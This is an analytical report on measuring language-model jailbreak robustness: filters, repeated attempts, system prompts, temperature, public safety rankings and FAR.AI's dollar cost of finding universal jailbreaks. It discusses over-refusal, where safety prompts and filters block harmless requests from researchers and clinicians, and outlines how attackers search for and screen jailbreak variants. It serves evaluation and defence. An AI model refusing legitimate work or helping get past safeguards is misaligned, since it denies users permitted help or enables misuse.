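| TAP on GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon on GPT-4o | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Crescendo on GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| DeepInception on GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 27% | 12% | 0% |

The last three columns show the share of all attempts that each filter left unflagged, including attempts that produced no harmful answer, so they are not success rates with a filter in place. In the bottom row, DeepInception obtained a harmful answer only 6% of the time, but OpenAI's filter left 27% of attempts unflagged. Most of those must have been attempts that the model refused or answered harmlessly, so an output filter had nothing to catch.

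The true success rate with a filter can't exceed either figure, and the two figures together also set a minimum. For TAP on Mistral 7B with OpenAI's filter, the possible range is only 26% to 28%, because the attack beat the model almost every time. For TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with the same filter, the range is 4% to 38%. So the filters clearly helped in some cases, but the published rates often don't show by how much.

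The cost in wrongly blocked requests varied enormously. When Xin and colleagues gave the filters plain prompts without jailbreaks, the results were:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard, another Meta classifier, flagged almost every jailbreak but also every harmless prompt, so its detection rate is not evidence of protection. The finding that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique therefore depends mainly on o3. That filter took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per attack, which would be slow and expensive for a free chat app.

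The harmless prompts were deliberately close to harmful ones. One asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved. The filters would presumably block a smaller share of ordinary traffic, but they would block historians, nurses and others who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons more often than other users.

### What gets past two layers

Suppose that a model gives harmful help in 40% of attacks, and that a filter catches 90% of those failures. The share that gets through is

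P(harm) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model fails) = 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%

A test of the model alone would report 40%, ten times the rate for the whole system.

The calculation needs the filter's catch rate on attacks that beat this particular model, but a company may know only that the filter catches 90% of attacks in general. If the filter and the model fail independently, 4% of attacks still get through. If every attack the filter misses also beats the model, 10% get through. If the filter misses only attacks that the model refuses, none get through.

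In practice, the model's and the filter's failures probably overlap, since a request that hides its purpose well can get past both. Xin and colleagues saw signs of this with two Llama models, where most attacks failed but those that worked tended to be stealthier and harder to filter. Adding a second filter that also catches 90% would reduce the 4% to 0.4% if the two filters fail independently, but would not reduce it at all if they miss the same attacks.

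Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. The filter still makes a difference, because without it each attempt would have a 40% chance, and the attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts.

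This formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is then

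1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The smaller α is, the more requests there are that almost never succeed, and the more slowly the total rises. The table compares three cases in which the average chance on a single attempt is 4%. The middle case takes α = 0.4 from one of Feng and colleagues' simulations and sets β at 9.6 to give the right average.

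| Attempts per request | Every request has a 4% chance | Chances vary between requests | 4% of requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 25% | 4% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% | 4% |

A benchmark that tries each request once can't distinguish these cases, although their risks are very different. Feng and colleagues found that 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. They also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, simple random changes to the text succeeded less often than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

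Repeating a harmful request can get it answered even without a jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 50 harmful requests 100 times each at the standard settings and checked the answers by hand. About 42% of the requests succeeded at least once and the rest never did, which suggests that the chance of success varies between requests.

A benchmark that sends each prompt once also misses the benefit of account suspensions, which limit how often an attacker can try.

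### System prompts and the willingness to refuse

A tester has to decide whether to use no system prompt, one that stresses safety, or the one from a particular product. This choice can differ even between evaluations that use the same questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* notes that the original evaluation of that benchmark used two system-prompt conditions, whereas the HELM leaderboard ran it with no system prompt. Mistral's API has an optional safety prompt that developers can turn on with a single setting, so a tester who keeps the default settings does not test it.

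*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under 72 system prompts. Some prompts stressed refusing, while others stressed answering directly or asking for clarification. Ten open-weight models each received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones.

A safety prompt might make a model better at telling the two kinds apart, or it might simply make the model refuse more of both. To separate these effects, Gupta and Tanwisuth used two measures from signal detection theory:

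d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

The prompts mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower with the latter for all 13 models. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. More detailed instructions also made the models refuse more readily without reliably improving d′. At the average d′ of about 2.37, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from roughly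 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

Results from *PsychoSafe* (2026) fit this pattern. A safety prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. These changes increased d′ only from 1.34 to 1.50, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04. A benchmark containing only unsafe requests would show a large safety improvement but not the increase in refusals of safe requests.

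Safety prompts can still help. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the parts of a harmful request across a long text. Adding a prompt to consider what the parts meant together improved safety in all three models tested, but the effect on harmless requests varied by model.

The evidence is much more limited for the strongest models. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each. Their automated grader agreed with a human rater on just 69% of a sample of those models' answers. It also put refusals that offer a safe alternative in a separate category, which the analysis did not count as refusals, so models trained to respond that way can appear to refuse less often than they do. The study did not test any product's full system prompt, which would combine many instructions. Wang and colleagues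 compared chatbots with their APIs and found that adding publicly circulated product prompts barely narrowed the gap between them.

### Temperature, reasoning level and answer length

Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Testers often set it to 0 to make results repeatable. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four attacks on five open-weight models and found that changing the target's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Part of the study used as few as ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a result by ten points.

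The effect of temperature may depend on the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that one attack succeeded 2% of the time at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. Another attack's success rate varied between 0% and 18% with no clear pattern. If people normally use a product at a higher temperature, a test at 0 could miss most of the product's vulnerability to the first attack. Repeating the test at 0 would not help much, because many of the answers would be the same.

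A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

The judge model also has a temperature setting, and Monteuuis and colleagues found that it could matter more than the target's. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated it harmful all ten times. Under this rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. The rule is unusually strict and exaggerates the problem, but testers can avoid the problem by keeping the judge's temperature at 0.

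For reasoning models, the tester also chooses how much the model reasons before it answers. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models notice harmful requests, using three attacks at low, medium and high effort. Two of the attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level, and the success rate of the third, weaker attack also changed little. But these attacks target the reasoning process, so the result may not carry over to ordinary harmful requests.

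*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether extra reasoning makes models safer. It cites earlier work in which poorly safeguarded models recognised harmful prompts and leaned towards refusing for most of their reasoning, then shifted away from refusal just before they answered. Extra reasoning would do little to fix a failure that comes so late.

The effect of limiting answer length has the least evidence behind it. Mazeika and colleagues' warning about length concerned cruder judges, and none of the newer studies here repeats the test with a modern judge. A tight limit would probably lower the attack success rate by cutting answers off before they reach the harmful details, but it would not stop a customer who can ask the model to continue.

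### Filters that developers and hosts control

Some filters are API settings. Google's current Gemini API documentation, *Safety settings*, lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreak prompts. A developer can block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, extend the block to medium or low probability, or turn the filter off. The threshold is based on probability rather than severity, so a filter can let through very harmful content that scores below it.

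For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off by default. Other protections always apply, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says they cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. A test of a recent Gemini model at default settings therefore includes these fixed protections but none of the adjustable filters.

According to an older version of its documentation, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default in every category. According to a later version, it kept that default for some models but blocked nothing by default on newer stable ones, with exceptions for election-related content. The same test script, if it leaves the filter setting blank, could therefore have run with the filters on in the past and with them off today. A fall in the model's score between the two runs could be due entirely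 to the new default.

Google's documentation does not show how each threshold affects the number of harmful answers, but a tester could measure this. Developers can set the system to block nothing but still return its safety ratings. A tester could then work out from a single run at that setting which answers each threshold would have blocked.

The tester must also decide how to count blocked requests, which the Gemini API returns as errors. Suppose a filter blocks 20 of 100 requests and the model gives harmful answers to 16 of the other 80. The attack success rate is 16% if blocked requests count as failed attacks, but 20% if the software discards them as technical errors.

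Cloud hosts can add their own defaults. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, puts content filters around the OpenAI models it hosts, so a score from OpenAI's own API may not apply to a company that uses the same model through Azure. An earlier Google guide, *Understand and use safety settings*, listed a default for Google's cloud platform that blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm. Hosts may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that hosts disclose such changes incompletely. None of these sources measured how much Azure's filters change a model's score.

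## Public safety rankings: Artificial Analysis, Gray Swan and the Future of Life Institute

Anyone who compiles a public safety ranking has to settle these configuration questions for dozens of models, and three current rankings reflect very different choices. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index, which scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how often attacks break a model's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies, with benchmark scores as only part of its evidence.

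| | Artificial Analysis | Gray Swan | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models | Models | Companies |
| Tests | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Private items, with attacks from public contests | Other groups' public benchmarks |
| Other evidence | None | None | Company documents, a survey, news reports |
| Result | Weighted mean of two rates | For misuse tests, the chance that one attempt succeeds | Letter grades from a panel |

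### Closed models with filters, open models without

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on quality, speed and price, launched its index on 1 December 2026. Four of its five evaluations are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when attacked with common techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with chemical weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer.

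So that a model can't win by refusing everything, Artificial Analysis combines two rates in a mean that gives refusals more weight. The simplest score of this kind is

S = wR + (1 − w)C, with w > ½

where R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and C is the share of harmless requests that it answers. Suppose refusals count double, so that w is ⅔. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 72% of harmless ones scores 89.3. So does a model that refuses 85% and answers 98%, although it fails to refuse harmful requests more than seven times as often. Someone worried mainly about misuse should look at the refusal rate by itself, which the company also charts.

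How Artificial Analysis accesses the models has a larger effect on what the ranking means. It tests closed models through the developers' own endpoints, where any API filters can act, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It reasons that a motivated attacker would reach the models in these ways, which is fair, since nobody who downloads a model has to install a filter.

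But the comparison then mixes training with filtering. If a closed model and an open one each refuse 80% of harmful requests, and a filter on the closed model's API catches 90% of the rest, the closed model would score 98% on the index and the open one 80%, a gap due entirely to the filter. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker in which open-weight models fared worst. A ranking set up like Artificial Analysis's would tend to produce that result even if every company trained its models equally well.

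A local test also misses any filters in the developer's own service, such as DeepSeek's control system. Comparisons among open models are fairer because they all run without filters.

### Refusals by the model and refusals by the API

When a closed model's API returns a refusal, it may come from the model or from a filter around it. The difference matters to customers who get the same model from a cloud host, where the filter may differ.

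*RefusalBench* sent the same biology prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026 and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The company behind a model predicted refusal, but the company's country did not. The odds of a refusal, meaning the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing, were 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as for other models. If other models refused 10% of the time, for example, the rate through Anthropic's API would be about 70%.

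The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 77.6 after accounting for similarity between answers from the same model. But 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy reason code, and the researchers concluded that the effect probably comes from the access route rather than the models' weights. The shared code doesn't prove that a filter stopped each request, but such uniformity would be surprising if several models were declining in their own words.

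A high refusal rate on these prompts isn't necessarily good, because many of them concern legitimate research, and a ranking by total refusals would reward a company for blocking biologists who do that work. The team also included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

Testers can record API blocks and the model's own refusals separately. If the filter blocks a share b of the requests and the model refuses a share r of those that reach it, the total refusal rate is

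b + (1 − b)r

If an input filter blocks 60% of requests and the model refuses half of the rest, together they stop 80%. Without the filter, the model's refusal rate on the full test could be higher than 50%, because the filter removes the most obvious requests first and the model might have refused nearly all of those too. Testers can measure the model's own refusal rate only with the filter switched off, and outsiders rarely get that access.

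### One attempt against the newest models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. It gets attacks from public contests, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are facing. It has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Its chemical and biological tests cover 54 models and use both single messages and longer conversations. These are the rates for three models from November 2026:

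| Model | Chemical weapons, broken in one attempt | Biological weapons, broken in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The attacks worked about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra in the chemical test, and about twice as often in the biological one. The gap between the two OpenAI models is small enough that it could be due to chance, depending on how many attacks Gray Swan ran.

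An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts depends on how much vulnerability varies between requests. In the chemical test, that chance could be from 1.4% to 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra and from 5.7% to 44% for Gemini 4 Neon. Because the ranges overlap, the one-attempt rates don't show which model would better resist ten attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than either range indicates.

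Arena, a model-ranking company separate from Gray Swan's contests of the same name, has tested how repetition affects open-weight models acting as agents. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and ran each five times on 15 models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs, but 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. For the weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. Repetition therefore helps an attacker, but much less than it would if all requests were equally likely to succeed, in which case that model would have reached 95%.

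The type of attack can also change the ranking. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several turns, and the two methods ranked the models differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what it costs to break them reliably.

Gray Swan's contest figures also show that success depends heavily on the attacker. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which produced a break. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. A low break rate per message can therefore hide a group of skilled people who succeed repeatedly.

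Outsiders can reuse Gray Swan's charts and data under an open licence, see when it took each measurement and follow corrections in a changelog. They can't rerun the private tests or read the answers it counted as breaks, so it's hard to judge whether a 2.9% break rate reflects detailed help with a weapon or something closer to a textbook passage. They also can't tell from the rate alone whether training or a filter stopped the other 97.1%.

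### How much benchmarks count towards company grades

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. It has 37 indicators in six domains, and four are benchmark results: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench 2024, TrustLLM and a dashboard from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that combines six tests. AIR-Bench tests models with 5,694 requests based on regulations and company policies, and TrustLLM also covers topics such as truthfulness and privacy.

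All four belong to a domain called Current Harms, along with five other indicators that include user privacy, military use and the company's record of incidents. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

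The benchmarks therefore have no fixed weight. If a reviewer weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, the benchmarks would make up 4/9 of that domain and about 7% of the overall grade. If a reviewer ignored the other five indicators, the benchmarks would reach their maximum share, one-sixth of the overall grade.

| Company and model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) | Current Harms grade |
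|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B− |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C− |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C− |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D− |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
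| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

xAI matched Google DeepMind on three of the benchmarks and beat it on the fourth, yet xAI got an F and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers pointed to reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including minors. Meta has no scores on any of the four benchmarks but still received a D−. These grades may be sensible judgements about the companies, but they are poor evidence of how a model would do on a red-teaming test.

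Gemini 3.1 Pro's HELM score of 0.87 matches the average of its five component scores only if one excludes its 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70, barely above Mistral's. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so guessing should score about a third, and the zero most likely reflects a problem with the format of the answers. Excluding it is reasonable, but Mistral's average includes a BBQ score of 0.14, which is also worse than guessing. Without BBQ, Mistral's average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.8.

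### Tests that no longer separate the leading models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are mostly noise. The Stanford catalogue AIMS marks HELM's versions of Anthropic Red Team and HarmBench as saturated, each with results from 81 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page also marks XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, as saturated.

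In the Future of Life Institute's index, all eight models scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on Anthropic Red Team, and three scored 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts. A model that passes all 100 could still fail up to about 3% of similar requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test therefore can't distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 0.03% one, which is a large difference for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

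Saturated tests can still identify weak models. HarmBench scores ranged from 0.47 for Mistral Large 3 to 0.99 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 Max, and GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest. These tests are much less useful for choosing between companies near the top.

The CAIS dashboard includes expert virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse, and these separate some models that HarmBench does not. Qwen3.6 Max failed to refuse 99.5% of them and GPT-5.5 failed to refuse 84%, though both have near-perfect HarmBench scores. Claude Opus 4.7, which did slightly worse on HarmBench, failed to refuse 42.3%. Virologists have good reasons to ask such questions, so a company may intend its model to answer some of them. But a near-perfect score on plain harmful requests is not evidence that a model is cautious with expert ones.

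Newer benchmarks become saturated too. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, most of which were not safety tests. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% for those under two years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

The judge can also push scores towards one end of the scale. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) swapped the scoring methods of several harm benchmarks. In the ForbiddenQuestions test, the original scorer rated 97.4% of answers unsafe, which left almost no room to tell models apart. With the same prompts, JailbreakBench's scorer gave an unsafe rate of about 12%, and other scorers gave rates between 29% and 45%. Replacing the judge might therefore make a test useful again without new prompts.

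### Whether new or secret prompts change the order

Developers are more tempted to train on test prompts, which researchers call contamination, when they all use the same few tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates AIR-Bench with modernised prompts. It tested 14 models on both versions with the same judge, and scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first on both versions with 1.00. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B improved slightly. The new prompts therefore changed the gaps between models and probably some of the lower rankings.

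Those perfect scores also depend on the judge. The Future of Life Institute lists GPT-5.5 at 0.93 on the 2024 prompts, compared with 1.00 in the newer study. That 0.07 gap is larger than the average effect of replacing the prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a much larger drop when it tested filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter on the public prompts, scored 91.0% on them but only 33.8% on the new ones. The researchers suspect overfitting or contamination. However, the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid harmful requests behind professional reasons for asking. Such hidden requests are harder to catch even for a filter that has seen neither set, so the 57-point drop can't all be evidence of contamination.

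A cleaner test would compare the fall for the model in question, A, with the fall for a similar model, B, whose training ended before anyone published the prompts:

(public score of A − new score of A) − (public score of B − new score of B)

If the new prompts are just harder, both models' scores should fall by about the same amount and the result should be near zero. A large positive result would suggest that model A had learned the public test. The method works only if the new prompts would otherwise be about equally hard for both models. MLCommons is well placed to run a similar comparison because AILuminate has both hidden and public prompts.

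Until someone does this for leading chat models, the case for secrecy, though strong, rests more on common sense than on measurement.

### Secrecy and commercial ties

Outsiders can find mistakes in public tests. Other researchers could rescore ForbiddenQuestions because they had its prompts. If a private benchmark had a scorer that strict, customers would see the bad results but couldn't check them. Private prompts are probably still better for ranking the newest models, provided that someone independent can inspect them. Without that inspection, readers have to trust the evaluator, and its business relationships matter more.

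Gray Swan has close ties to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan's contest platform among those that tested GPT-5 before its release. In August 2024, OpenAI announced that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter had joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Gray Swan also sells protection for AI models under the name Cygnet, and its tracker includes results for an Nvidia model labelled with that name.

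Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which build models. The other partners include Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale. Scale created FORTRESS, one of the tests in the index, and Meta created CyberSecEval. On the same day, Nvidia released a toolkit based on its work with Microsoft, which the Chinese news site IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) describes as combining risk definitions, evaluation methods and extra training to reduce the risks. Developers who use the toolkit may make their models safer, or may just make them better at whatever the shared definitions cover, and it would be hard to distinguish the two using a ranking built on similar definitions.

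The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it campaigns on AI policy and has its own stake in the results. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

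A tie can affect a result without anyone acting in bad faith. If Gray Swan's earlier work for OpenAI included attacks like those in the tracker, OpenAI could have trained its models against them, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low break rates could partly reflect that training. The model would still be better protected against those attacks, but comparing it with Gemini 4 Neon would be unfair if Google had less opportunity to train against them. To judge whether the comparison is fair, outsiders would need to know which attacks each developer had already seen, and when.

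## FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to break four models

Gray Swan publishes the chance that one attack succeeds, but an outsider can't infer from it how much effort it takes to get past a company's safeguards reliably. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tried to express that effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in July: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They sent every request through the companies' own APIs, so any filters there could act.

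### The requests, the attacks and the funnel

The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests that would be dangerous to answer whatever reason the person gave. A language model drafted these, and two outside specialists rated each one. The specialists disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where harmful and industrial questions can look alike. The other half have an explicit harmful purpose, and no specialists reviewed them.

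Without a jailbreak, the models almost never complied. Timm and colleagues asked each of the 360 questions ten times and counted a model as complying if any of its ten answers was harmful. Grok complied with 15 questions, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude with none. A benchmark of plain requests would therefore have made the four models look nearly equal.

The attacks come from a toolkit of 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations, or variants, at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Every variant is a fixed script that does not change in response to the model's answers.

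Running 1,500 variants on all 360 requests against four models would take more than two million attempts, so the team used a funnel:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

A variant that passes stage 3 counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain, meaning that it worked on at least 75% of the domain's requests. It may fail completely in the other four domains. Luck matters near the threshold, since a variant that works 70% of the time in the long run would still get at least 54 successes out of 72 about one time in five.

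In stage 1, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Gemini and Grok ran at their highest. Timm and colleagues believe that more reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the medium setting put Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, at a disadvantage.

### Two models with hundreds of universal jailbreaks and two with none

| Model | Random variants that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert's variants that were universal (of 500) | Cost to find one by random search |
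|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

These totals count a variant once if it is universal in at least one domain. Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many such variants as random search, but the expert's pool was only half the size, so the gap in success rates is wider. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of those from random search, or about 12 times the rate. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%, or about 26 times the rate. The expert was one person who put the variants together from experience, without tuning them to any model.

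The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. Across the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search is therefore a good guide to where these models are weak, but it badly understates how easily a skilled person can break them.

In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 either. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which introduces an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also singles out biology as the exception for Gemini and Grok.

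The expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI seems to have strengthened the biological safeguards without doing the same elsewhere. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

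### How FAR.AI turns counts into dollars

The $58 and $278 figures come from a simple average:

average cost = money spent testing the model / universal jailbreaks found

The random search on Grok found 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, which implies a total cost of about $3,650, or $3.65 per variant. About one variant in 16 was universal. The search on Gemini cost about $5,000, but only one variant in 56 was universal.

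An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and an average of this kind can mislead if most of the successes are small variations on one idea. Such successes sit close together in the pool, so someone searching at random may take longer to come across any of them. An appendix by Timm and colleagues therefore models a thrifty attacker who tries each variant on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is

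cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one request, s is the share of variants that pass the eight-request screen, and V is the number of variants in the pool. W is the expected number of variants that pass both tests. R starts at 1 and rises as the successful variants become more alike.

The figure of 103 is the sample size needed to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. With that sample size, the attacker has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

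For Grok in the chemical domain, the formula gives $102. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 requests on every variant would pay $719. FAR.AI doesn't publish c or s, but the ratio of the two costs gives an estimate of s. If the screen rarely throws away a good variant, then

[8 + 95s] / 103 ≈ 102 / 719

and s is about 0.07. The thrifty attacker sends eight requests for every variant and the remaining 95 for only about 7 variants in every 100. That averages fewer than 15 requests per variant and cuts the cost by 86%. The assumption about the screen is reasonable, because a variant that works 75% of the time would survive it 97% of the time.

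These are the thrifty attacker's costs in each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Grok is cheaper to break in every domain where FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the 75% threshold and other settings, but the ranking of the models never changed.

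The order of the domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, gives a simple average of $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest domain. In the thrifty attacker's costs, cyber is instead the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies of one another, which only the thrifty attacker's formula penalises. The dollar figures are much better for comparing models than for deciding which domain needs attention first.

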